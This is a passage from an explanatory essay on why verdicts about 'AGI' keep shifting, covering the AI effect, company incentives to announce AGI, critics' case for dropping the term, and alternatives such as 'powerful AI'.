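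### Why the verdicts keep shifting

When a machine masters a task that people thought required intelligence, they often decide that the task didn't require it after all, which researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an odd paradox in which the field loses credit for each problem it solves and is left with the ones it hasn't solved. A common version, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were once AI research problems, and most people now regard them as ordinary phone features.

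Wounded pride may partly explain why people change the test for AGI, as Belkin suggests when he compares AI to the theories of Copernicus and Darwin, which also displaced people from a privileged position. But changing the test can be the right response to new evidence. Deep Blue, for example, gave researchers good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

A rough way to judge whether a new requirement for AGI is fair is to ask whether an ordinary person would meet it. Most people can remember what they did last week, so it is reasonable to ask the same of an AGI. But a critic who requires a Pulitzer-calibre novel, which few people could write, has moved from AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester accuses Marcus of this, saying that he helped to write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, but Marcus agreed the bet on those tasks ten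 months before the definition appeared. Forrester has a better case against anyone who now treats the bet as the minimum standard for AGI.

Companies, by contrast, have reasons to say that AGI has arrived. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, whereas the leading laboratories have been trying to erase it. Announcing AGI lets a company present a product release as a historic event. It also helps Nvidia by suggesting that buying more chips produces more intelligence. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion. 吴 notes later reports that the plan might change.

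The pressure isn't always towards declaring success. While AGI still had contractual consequences, how it was measured could affect OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. AGI no longer has those consequences, and Siegler argues that the company now has nothing to lose by using it as a marketing term. He thinks this is bad for everyone else, because grand announcements add to the public backlash when daily life stays the same. He gives the example that his computer still can't get his mother home from the airport, even though AGI is supposedly here.

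### Would it be better to drop the term?

Hanna and Bender think the term "AGI" does more harm than good. They argue that it is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. In their view, it makes a word-predicting program sound ready to fill gaps in social services or solve climate change, and it gives powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems. They link promises of AGI to huge investments in data centres and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask what social or political problem the speaker is trying to cover up.

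Abandoning the term "AGI" wouldn't stop promises about what the technology can do. In an example cited by critics of the term, the governor of California suggested that plain "AI" could help solve traffic and homelessness. Some politicians and executives already make such claims about "superintelligence".

In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement about goals, and that aiming for generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue a variety of them and involve more people in choosing them. This advice would help a hospital that needs a system to read scans, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers can't foresee most of what users will ask.

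Some companies already use other terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" has picked up too many vague meanings. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a system that matches or exceeds leading experts in most important fields, works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each much faster than a person. This is more specific than most definitions of AGI. It includes the number of copies, which other definitions rarely mention but which matters a great deal for the effects on science and jobs. Because the system would far exceed an ordinary person's abilities, "powerful AI" can't replace "AGI" for anyone who wants to know whether machines have reached the human level.

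The phrase "powerful AI" also leaves out breadth. A system that designed excellent missiles and could do nothing else would be powerful in the everyday sense. "AGI" keeps attention on whether one system can do many kinds of task. It also connects today's arguments to decades of earlier ones, including tests proposed before any company had a model to sell. A new term would lose that connection and could become just as vague, as "super intelligence" did when US agencies had to start using it for all AI. Speakers such as Brockman and Huang could keep the term "AGI" and remove much of the confusion by adding a sentence that says whose definition they mean and which system they tested.
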